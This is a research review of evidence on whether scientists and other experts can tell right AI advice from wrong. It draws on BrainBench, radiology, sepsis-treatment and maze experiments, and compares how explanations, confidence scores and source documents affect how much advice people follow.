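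Lowering one's opinion of a tool after an error can be reasonable, since the error may reveal a fault that will recur, or the user may have expected too much. Rejecting the tool is a mistake when the researcher switches to something worse. Even an AI that is right 90% of the time, with errors that occur independently, has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten recommendations. A researcher who stops using it after the first mistake will probably miss a lot of good advice.

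Algorithm aversion may be weaker in research than in these experiments, where participants had to accept or reject the model's predictions wholesale. Scientists can usually change a suggestion before acting on it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output even slightly.

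Scientists may also reject AI suggestions out of concern for their reputations. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which skilled workers have good reasons to disagree with an algorithm more often than unskilled workers do. Disagreement then becomes a sign of skill, so workers may override the algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are. This could happen in a group meeting or on a grant panel, but it is less likely to explain survey answers that colleagues never see.

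### Having no way to check

A scientist who can't check a suggestion has to judge it by how plausible it looks, and the experiment by Si and colleagues suggests that this is a poor guide. Ratings of ideas before and after they were carried out were mostly only weakly correlated. For AI ideas, the more exciting an idea had seemed, the less exciting the finished project tended to be, so discarding the least exciting ones at the start would have lost some of the better projects. This is only indirect evidence about mistaken rejections, because the reviewers scored the ideas but did not decide which to drop.

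Checking an AI suggestion is much easier in some fields than in others. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that software can check a formal proof in seconds, whereas trying to make a new material can take months and give a result that is hard to interpret. A chemist may therefore have to accept or reject a suggested compound without knowing whether it would work.

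The chemist may still be right to refuse, even if she can't fully explain why. Laboratories learn which procedures fail and which measurements are misleading, but publish little of this, so it may be missing from a language model's training data. Suggestions from an AI that has such records deserve more attention. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study of vanadium selenites, a family of crystals, in which a model trained on unpublished failed experiments chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did.

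### AI designs that physicists doubted

In the clearest case of an expert doubting a correct AI suggestion, Mario Krenn at first thought that a quantum optics design "must be wrong". The design came from PyTheus, a program that is not a language model. The established method starts with two pairs of entangled photons and makes a joint measurement on one photon from each pair, which leaves the other two entangled. The new design needed neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement. *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (2024) reports the successful test in China and says that the result challenged a long-standing belief that both were necessary.

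Krenn's doubt is more surprising because his group already knew the principle behind the design. The design uses path identity, a technique that arranges light sources so that nobody can tell which source produced which photon. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about unexpected AI solutions, Krenn recalls that an earlier program led the group to this technique. He had expected each of two light sources to produce one pair of photons, but in the program's solution, it was undetermined which source had produced them. The group published an explanation in 2017. A few years later, another program used the same principle for a different purpose, and Krenn did not recognise it at first.

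The group could check the design with a calculation before anyone built it, so their doubt did little harm. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) has since extended the idea to more complicated kinds of entanglement. But Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2022) present many other PyTheus designs in *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus*, and one success doesn't tell us how often physicists are wrong to doubt them.

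Rana Adhikari had a similar reaction to the AI's design for the LIGO gravitational-wave detector. He told Quanta Magazine that if students had proposed it, he would have said, "No, no, that's ridiculous". The team spent months figuring out why the design should work. The predicted gain in sensitivity comes from calculations, and only a detector built to this design could confirm it.

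## Can experts spot the errors of an AI that is usually right?

Experts often have knowledge that an AI lacks, but on average they haven't used it well enough to make better decisions than a strong AI makes alone. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with scientists. The closest test compared neuroscientists' predictions with those of language models, but the neuroscientists didn't see the models' predictions. The best evidence on how experts use an AI's predictions comes from radiologists.

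### Neuroscientists and language models on the same test

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called BrainBench. The researchers took 200 recent abstracts from the Journal of Neuroscience and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. The task was to pick the real abstract. For the language models, the researchers measured how surprising each version was to the model and counted the less surprising one as its choice.

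The 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdocs and faculty, were right 63.4% of the time. The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and every model beat the human average. Human accuracy rose only to 66.2% when the count was limited to answers from people whose self-rated expertise on the abstract was in the top fifth. The models included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which date from 2023 and are weak by current standards.

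A model might pick the real abstract by recognising which sentence sounds more natural, without being able to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues checked this by showing the models only the altered sentences. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models must have used the background and methods too. However, models do not seem to need to read as people do. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up, found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench.

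A neuroscientist could have improved on such a model by overriding it, but only with some sign of when she was right and the model was wrong. Suppose that their errors are unrelated. In 100 abstracts, they would disagree on about 42, and the model would be right on 30 of these and the neuroscientist on 12. She would get 93 of the 100 abstracts right if she always knew which of them was right, but 63 if she always trusted herself.

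Confidence could help experts tell when the AI is wrong. Both the neuroscientists and the models were right more often when they were more confident. The difficulty of an abstract for the neuroscientists also correlated only weakly with its difficulty for the models (0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another).

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) used these differences to combine the human and model answers. Their method treats each answer as a vote for one version of the abstract, multiplies it by the voter's confidence and by a weight learned from cases with known answers, and adds up the results. A neuroscientist who is very sure can therefore outvote a model with low confidence in the other version.

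Researchers tested teams of language models, with and without a neuroscientist, on 100 abstracts that GPT-4 had altered. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, which made seven possible teams, counting each model alone as a team. Adding a neuroscientist improved all seven, but it no longer helped reliably when the researchers left out confidence.

The neuroscientists' answers evidently contained information that the models lacked. But a formula combined the answers, and the neuroscientists never had to decide whether to follow an AI, so we don't know whether they could have made the same gains by looking at a model's answer and using their own judgement. Yáñez and colleagues also left out the best models on the test, because human help may not improve the answers of a much stronger model.

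### Later tests in other sciences

In other sciences, AI predictions are often much less reliable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Most questions required a number or a free-form answer, which makes guessing harder than on BrainBench. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and experts working in their own subfields got about 20%.

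The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results could be predicted. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated lowest and about 80% on those they rated highest. The models were also more accurate on the questions the experts rated as feasible, but the models' own ratings were almost unrelated to their accuracy.

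An expert might therefore be able to judge which questions to trust the AI on before seeing its predictions. But she can answer most of those questions herself. They are also a minority, because with an overall accuracy of 20%, the experts can have given the top rating to no more than about a fifth of the questions.

The models' confidence was informative on BrainBench but not on SciPredict, perhaps because the researchers measured it differently. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities that a model assigned to each text. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence, since commercial systems typically don't reveal those probabilities. Scientists who use these systems usually can't see the probabilities either.

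Newer models may be better at stating their uncertainty. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast each effect and give a range. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to be less accurate, so an economist could use the width to decide which forecasts to doubt. Vivalt didn't test human forecasters on the same studies.

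Researchers who find an AI reliable on one task may have little reason to trust it on the next. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models how proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect performance. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of the changes. But the real outcomes accounted for 81% of the variation in GPT-6 Astra's predictions on one task and only 2% on another.

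Comparisons with people have also had mixed results. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters at predicting the results of American survey experiments. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that people got 73.0% of yes-or-no questions about advances in AI research right, while GPT-4o got 52.5%. The human participants answered after many of the events had happened, though they were told to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

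### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Across many kinds of task, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) established this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people with AI scored 0.23 below the better of the two in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores so that results on different scales can be combined.

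People and AI working together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Stubbornness could produce this pattern even if people can't tell right advice from wrong. Suppose a person and an AI choose between two answers, and the person usually sticks to their own. If the person is more accurate, they are right in most disagreements, so they will mostly override wrong advice. If the AI is more accurate, most of their overrides will be wrong, which puts them below the 50% correct needed to break even. This may not be the whole explanation, but it means that a team's success doesn't prove its human member can spot errors.

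Generative AI has not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone but 0.35 below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The confidence intervals of the 2024 and 2026 estimates overlap, so human-AI teams haven't necessarily become worse.

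People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, but the researchers had not randomly assigned that arrangement across experiments, so some other difference between the experiments may explain the result. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments cover creative work as well as decisions, and crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. The averages are therefore only a rough guide to what would happen if a biologist used an AI to choose hypotheses.

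### How radiologists weigh an AI's predictions

Radiologists are more like scientists than crowd workers are, because they interpret ambiguous evidence in a field they have trained in for years. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability of each abnormality. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probability estimates, the patient's clinical history or both. The AI was trained only on X-rays, so the history gave the radiologists information the AI lacked.

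There was no record of the true diagnoses, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. A statistical combination of a radiologist's opinion and the AI's output would have been more accurate than 86% of the participants.

The participants did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did. The average for AI assistance combined benefits in some cases with harm in others:

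- It helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and hurt when the AI was uncertain.
- It helped when the radiologist would otherwise have been uncertain, and hurt when the radiologist would have been confident that the abnormality was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute these results to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

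Someone can give an AI's prediction too little weight and still move too far towards it. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of disease, sees a shadow on the X-ray and raises the odds to 3 to 1. The AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and also implies odds of 3 to 1.

| How she uses the AI's prediction | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that it adds nothing new | 3 to 1 | 75% |
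| Treats it as independent evidence | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Treats it as independent, but gives it half weight | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |

In the last row, she gives the AI only half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, yet ends up too sure. Double counting makes the extra information harmful. If underweighting were her only mistake, she would move in the right direction but stop too soon, and the AI could not make her decisions worse.

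Scientists could easily make the same mistake, because language models learn from the papers that scientists read. A neuroscientist may take an AI's agreement as confirmation when both have relied on the same flawed study. The low correlation on BrainBench suggests that human and model opinions overlap less there, but each abstract received only a few human answers, and the resulting noise would make the overlap look smaller than it is. The overlap between models is clearly large, so if two models give the same answer, the second adds much less evidence than it seems to.

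Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it would usually be best to let either the radiologist or the AI decide a case alone. That conclusion depends on how the participants used the AI's advice. If radiologists learned to combine it correctly with their own judgment, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist with AI assistance. The AI was also an academic system from 2019 that gave probabilities without reasons. A current model that explains its answer gives an expert more to check, but the explanation could also persuade the expert to accept a wrong answer.

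### Why rare errors are hard to catch

As an AI becomes more accurate, a larger share of an expert's doubts about it will be mistaken. Suppose a biologist checks 1,000 AI labels by eye. She doubts 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones, whatever the AI's accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Wrong labels she doubts | Right labels she doubts | Share of her doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
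| 80% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 90% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 99% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 99.9% | about 1 | about 50 | 2% |

She is equally good at spotting errors in every row. With the 80% accurate AI, she can override every label she doubts. With the 99% accurate AI, doing so would introduce about 50 errors and remove only eight, so she has to investigate each doubt. About six in seven investigations will find nothing wrong. After a few weeks, she may reasonably start to assume that the AI is right whenever she doubts a label. That assumption is usually correct, but it also makes her dismiss the eight justified doubts.

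A scientist would probably get worse at spotting an AI's errors as they became rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which found that people monitoring for a rare signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as the session gets longer. People also pay less attention to information from an automated source. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a review that describes this as a cause of automation complacency, or insufficient checking of a system that seems reliable. Much of this research concerns people watching displays for long periods. A scientist's attention may decline less because she can work at her own pace and stop when she is tired.

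Experience may not correct the problem, because rare errors provide little feedback. If an AI is right 99% of the time and a researcher thoroughly checks 100 of its outputs, there is a 37% chance that she will find no errors. If the AI is right only 97% of the time, there is still about a 5% chance that she will find none. Finding no errors in 100 checks therefore doesn't establish whether the AI's error rate is 1% or 3%.

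Whether experts get feedback can also depend on the decision itself. Agarwal and colleagues could not use medical records to judge accuracy, partly because patients tend to get further tests only if a radiologist suspects something. When a radiologist and an AI both miss an abnormality, there may be no test to reveal the mistake. Similarly, when a scientist drops a hypothesis on an AI's advice, there may be no experiment to show that the advice was wrong.

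### What happens when the errors follow a pattern

Rare errors would be easier to catch if they followed a pattern that people could learn. In their symptom-checking experiment, von Felten and colleagues tested how lay people respond to such a pattern. Each participant used two AI tools. One was trained on equal numbers of cold, influenza and dengue cases. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases, so it suggested dengue too often.

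| | Balanced tool | Tool biased towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then switched to the AI's right answer | 55% | 12% |
| Right at first, and kept that answer when the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

With the biased tool, participants resisted more of the bad advice but rejected nearly all of the good advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some noticed the bias and stopped relying on the tool altogether instead of relying on it selectively. Participants abandoned a right answer in 25% of the cases where the biased tool was wrong, about twice as often as they accepted its help when it was right. With the balanced tool, participants did somewhat better than chance at telling right advice from wrong.

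Some of these wrong overrides may have been sensible. The instructions had described dengue as very rare in Europe, but the cases shown with the biased tool included a great many dengue patients. A participant who rejected a correct diagnosis of dengue may have done so because they believed the instructions.

Repeated advice also changed participants' first answers. Dengue became a more common first answer with the biased tool and a less common one with the balanced tool. An expert who gradually adopts an AI's mistakes will stop noticing them. A pathologist who has seen thousands of AI labels might start to classify cells the way the AI does, although nobody has shown that this happens to specialists.

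The researchers showed each participant 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each tool, so the experiment did not test rare errors. Keeping the visible accuracy at 50% for both tools let them compare the effects of the two error patterns. On a larger set of cases, the balanced tool was right 82% of the time and the biased one 73%.

Testing whether experts spot an AI's rare errors would cost far more. If 100 scientists each judged 50 predictions from an AI that was right 99% of the time, they would encounter only about 50 errors in total. Most would see one error or none, so the experimenters could hardly tell who was good at spotting them. They would also have to repeat the experiment with AIs of different accuracy to learn how accuracy affects detection. No such experiment with scientists appears to have been published by early December 2026.

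### The materials-science paper that MIT disavowed

A paper that seemed to fill this gap cannot be used as evidence. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, about AI use in a materials laboratory. It became widely known for the claim that top scientists can pick out an AI's good suggestions. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the paper was cited by The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress.

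MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025 after a confidential internal review. *Assuring an accurate research record* (MIT, 2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truthfulness of the research. MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and from the journal that was considering it. Privacy law prevented MIT from disclosing the review's outcome, so the statement doesn't explain what was wrong with the data.

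The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in a footnote to the paper, added that its findings "should not be relied on in academic or public discussions". Their warning also applies to reports and reviews that repeat the claim about top scientists without naming the paper. The claim could still be true, but readers who see it should check whether it rests on other data.

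## Which ways of presenting AI advice help people judge it?

People can judge AI advice best when it comes with something they can check more easily than they could find the answer themselves, such as a route drawn through a maze or a proof that a computer can verify. Most explanations only describe what influenced the AI, and they tend to change how much advice people follow without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Confidence scores can show a scientist where to look for errors if the AI is wrong more often when its scores are low, and source documents can do so if she reads them. Most of the evidence comes from lay people, and nearly all of it from AIs that were right 80% of the time or less.

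### Why explanations can persuade without informing

Explanations of AI advice usually list the features that counted most towards the AI's answer, such as particular words in a text. In an example from Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible. Someone who looks only at the highlighted words will probably follow the wrong advice.

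An AI may also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a reader who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves her no work.

In one experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people made predictions about criminal defendants with the help of an AI. Those who saw static explanations followed 85.9% of its advice and were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the AI alone. In every 100 decisions, they overrode about 14 recommendations, of which about ten were right and four were wrong, and they followed another 28 or 29 wrong ones. They would have caught slightly more errors by choosing which recommendations to override at random. People who saw interactive explanations did no better, overriding about nine right recommendations and three wrong ones. The reanalysis includes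 no group without explanations for this experiment, so it can't show whether the explanations caused the poor choices.

A second experiment included such a group. The AI was right 57.1% of the time, and its explanations highlighted either features relevant to the task or features related to gender.

| Per 100 decisions | No explanation | Task-relevant features | Gendered features |
|---|---|---|---|
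| Wrong adherence | 21.5 | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| Wrong overrides | 19.0 | 19.6 | 21.3 |
| Correct overrides | 21.4 | 19.4 | 22.2 |
| Correct decisions | 59.5 | 56.9 | 58.0 |

Neither explanation passes the break-even test. With the task-relevant features, people made two fewer correct overrides and 0.6 more wrong ones. With the gendered features, they made 0.8 more correct overrides but also 2.3 more wrong ones. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they fit the idea that explanations persuade people without informing them. People followed more advice when the AI's reasons looked respectable and less when they looked suspect, but they didn't get better at finding the errors in either case.

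A biologist could react to an AI's hypotheses in the same way. If a model recommends a drug target and mentions a well-known signalling pathway, the mention makes the recommendation sound sensible, but it would do the same for many targets that fail.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They compiled 29 experimental comparisons and checked whether people with AI explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People with explanations did so in all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. The two groups differ sharply, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the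 comparisons covered very different tasks.

In the best experiment on this idea, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 340 online participants decided which of four exits a maze led to. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people found it on their own in pilot tests. Half of the participants saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

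Showing the AI's path measurably reduced how often people followed wrong advice in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort the path saves. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking the AI's path, so the path saves hardly any. In a large maze, following a drawn line is much easier than searching for a route, so people are more willing to check the suggestion instead of just accepting it.

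Later experiments in the same series support this account. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the drawn path took less effort to follow, and when a right answer earned them more money. Wrong overrides were not a main measure, but participants were more accurate overall in the hardest mazes when the path was drawn, so any additional wrong overrides did not cancel out the benefit.

Mazes suit this kind of explanation unusually well because anyone can see that a line crosses a wall. The experimenters also made sure that every wrong answer came with such a line. Scientific mistakes are often harder to see, and recognising them takes knowledge of the field. But some scientific advice is almost as easy to check. If an AI gives a counterexample to a conjecture, a mathematician may need only a short calculation to check it. Similarly, the AI review of the cryptography preprint pointed to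 a specific gap that specialists could examine directly.

Such a check may also be able to confirm an answer but not refute it. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but another may lead to the same exit. Likewise, a theorem may be true even if the AI's proof of it is faulty, so a mathematician who rejects the theorem along with the proof may be wrongly overriding the AI.

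Rankings are harder to check than single answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI recommending which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. They predict that drawing all three routes would help a person check the recommendation, but drawing only the recommended one would not, because the person would still have to find the other two for comparison. If the same is true in research, an AI that ranks one hypothesis first should also present the evidence for its rivals, in a form that makes them easy to compare.

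For a single decision, whether an explanation helps someone check the AI's answer matters more than whether it describes how the AI reached it. For example, a model may find a theorem by trial and error, then write a proof that looks nothing like that search. A mathematician can check the theorem using the proof, but not using a faithful list of the model's millions of internal calculations.

### What a confidence score can and can't do

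A confidence score helps a person decide which advice to doubt, but only if the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low. An AI is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 95% of the labels it gives with 95% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a calibrated AI labels 100 cells. It gives 95% confidence to 80 of the labels and 70% confidence to the other 20.

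| Confidence | Labels | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 10 |

A biologist who has time to check 20 labels should check the ones with low confidence. She can find six errors among them, compared with about two in a random 20. But she shouldn't override all 20, because 14 are right. With two possible labels, low confidence alone justifies overriding the AI only if it is below 50%. Above that, she needs evidence of her own.

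A calibrated score isn't always useful. Since 90 of the 100 labels are right, the AI would be calibrated even if it gave every label 90% confidence, but the biologist couldn't tell from the scores which labels to check.

AlphaFold is the best-known scientific example of AI advice that comes with confidence scores. It scores each residue, or amino acid, in a protein from 0 to 100. The score estimates how closely the predicted structure around that residue will match an experimentally determined one. A score above 90 means very high confidence, while one below 50 often means that part of the protein has no fixed shape. A biologist can therefore rely on a protein's high-scoring core and ignore a low-scoring tail in the same prediction.

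Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). Many matched closely, but even some predictions with very high confidence differed from the data, both in the protein's overall shape and in local details. One reason is that a protein can change shape when it binds to another molecule, which those predictions did not take into account. The scores for individual residues also don't measure how well distant parts of the protein are positioned relative to each other. Two parts can each score above 90 and still be misplaced, so AlphaFold provides a separate estimate of that error. The study did not test how biologists use the predictions, so it gives no rates of wrong adherence or wrong overrides.

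People respond to stated confidence even when it is unrelated to accuracy. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They accepted 62.6% of the verdicts when the AI's stated certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right half the time at both levels, which meant the certainty score could not help anyone find the errors. If high certainty affected responses to right and wrong verdicts equally, it raised the acceptance rate for each by about 16 percentage points.

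The participants could not have known this, and relying on the score would have been sensible if the AI had been calibrated. But their behaviour shows why confident errors are dangerous. A scientist who has learned that a tool's high-scoring answers are usually right has little reason to look closely at the ones that are wrong.

A number that looks like a probability may not be one. In the same experiment, the AI called one claim false "with 31% certainty". Taken literally, this would mean that the claim was more likely to be true. The researchers had calculated the figure from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread, not from how often the model was right. Models' self-rated confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy on SciPredict. Before using such a score, a laboratory would have to compare it with known results from its own kind of data.

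### Putting the evidence next to the answer

Source documents let people check an AI's answer independently, but people often don't read them. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants followed links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time, and about 7% of the time for some health questions. In one of those experiments, participants followed wrong advice less often when answers came with sources, although few had opened the links. The presence of a source may have made people think harder or made the answer look more credible. The experimenters had also chosen reliable sources, whereas language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist.

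Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach by letting participants open two documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Each of the 208 participants judged eight claims, with up to five minutes for each, and chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

Participants were reasonably good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts, but also 35.7% of the wrong ones. Declining a verdict meant choosing more research, which is milder than overriding it because the participant might still accept a right verdict later. Scientists can often postpone a decision in the same way until they have another result.

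Everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so we don't know how well they would have done without it. The researchers varied only the explanation. Some participants saw reasons for the verdict, some saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and others saw just the verdict and the certainty score. The type of explanation, or the lack of one, made no significant difference to how much right or wrong advice participants followed.

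The explanations did make participants read less. Of those who got no real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. A good summary saves time, but a misleading one is more dangerous if it also discourages people from reading the source. In this experiment, the documents were short and the explanations quoted relevant passages, so contradictions were fairly easy to spot. An AI summary of a long scientific paper could omit an important limitation, and a scientist who didn't open the paper would miss it.

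The researchers left out the sources' names so that participants would not judge a document by its publisher. Some participants then treated statistics as a sign of quality. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing identified the sources as respectable. Scientists should be better at judging evidence because they can look up a paper and examine its methods, but they may also have much more to read.

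### Recommending one option or ruling some out

An AI can also leave more of the decision to the user, for example by listing several options or only warning against bad ones. This did not reduce wrong adherence in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treating it often have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

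In the experiment, 228 American critical care physicians each decided four to six difficult cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. A panel of five specialists had rated every treatment in advance, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal. The AI used data from similar past patients to estimate the risk of death for each treatment. Physicians saw either the one treatment with the lowest estimated risk, two or three low-risk options to consider, or one to three high-risk options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI advice.

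| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who got a single recommendation made far better choices than the AI. They also did significantly better than those who were told which options to avoid. But the gain over having no AI advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and neither of the other formats differed significantly from no advice.

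Sivaraman and colleagues also compared cases where the advice was good with cases where it was poor. A single recommendation increased wrong adherence. Physicians chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for those without advice, and the increase was not significantly different for good and poor advice. How often they chose a neighbouring treatment, one step away from the recommendation (such as one vasopressor instead of none), did vary with the quality of the advice. They chose neighbouring treatments less often than physicians without advice when the advice was good (21.3% compared with 48.7%) and more often when it was poor (38.8% compared with 25.5%), though the second difference could be due to chance.

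In the cases with poor advice, treatments close to the recommended one were much more likely to be optimal than those further away, so a physician could reject the exact recommendation and still benefit from it. When the advice instead listed options to consider, physicians moved towards them whether the list was good or poor. When a list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose those treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

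The physicians' comments may explain why the simpler format worked better, though they come from a small part of the sample. Seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of these had seen a single recommendation. Some who got several options found it confusing that the AI suggested such different treatments. In the group shown options to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do.

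The experiment used six cases, and the benefit of choosing a neighbouring treatment depends on where the best treatments happened to lie in those cases. Expert ratings also don't show whether a patient would have survived. Still, the result could carry over to scientific choices that people can adjust gradually. For example, a chemist who doubts a recommended furnace temperature can try one slightly higher, whereas a reviewer deciding whether a proof is valid has no neighbouring answer to choose. The result for options to avoid suggests that AI lists of hypotheses to drop may be risky, since a wrong entry could steer scientists away from a good idea.

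### An AI that analyses or argues back

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI. The recommender gave its answer and highlighted words for and against it. The analyser highlighted evidence for and against every option without recommending one, though it marked the two most likely. The devil's advocate presented evidence against the participant's answer, even if the AI agreed with that answer, and suggested another option.

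The 140 lay participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They answered first on their own, then saw the AI's contribution and answered again. People in pilot tests had sorted about 80% of the items correctly. One version of the AI was 90% accurate and the other 65%, and the researchers told participants which version they were seeing.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
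|---|---|---|
| Most accurate final answers | Recommender | Analyser, but significantly better only than the devil's advocate |
| Errors when the AI was wrong | Fewer with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Fewer with the analyser and the devil's advocate than with the recommender |
| Errors when the AI was right | Fewest with the recommender | More with the devil's advocate |

The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance in some comparisons, but increased under-reliance. With the 90% accurate AI, the increase in under-reliance matters more because most of the AI's recommendations are right.

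A devil's advocate that argues against a right answer may persuade the user that it is wrong. Participants were also reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate, and with the more accurate AI, they found it more mentally demanding than the analyser. Scientists might switch it off if they could.

The evidence on rare errors is limited. Each person who used the 90% accurate AI saw only two wrong answers, and each role had slightly more than 20 participants, so each role made fewer than about 50 decisions about wrong advice. The study also measured over-reliance broadly, counting any wrong final answer when the AI was wrong, even if the participant had rejected the AI's category and picked the other wrong one.

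### What would work when the AI is right 90% of the time?

No form of presentation has clearly passed the break-even test with an AI this accurate. Of these experiments, only the one by Ma and colleagues tested presentations with such an AI, and people made fewer correct decisions with either the analyser or the devil's advocate than with the recommender. This favours a plain recommendation, but the published results compare the roles with each other, not with the AI alone. The recommender also always came with highlighted words, so the experiment can't show whether the highlighting helped.

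| Presentation | AI accuracy in the test | Wrong adherence | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of features (Schoeffer and colleagues) | 57% | Up or down slightly, depending on the features | Up slightly |
| Path to check (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | 80% | Down in hard mazes | Not a main measure |
| High stated certainty (Warren and colleagues) | 50% | Probably up | Probably down |
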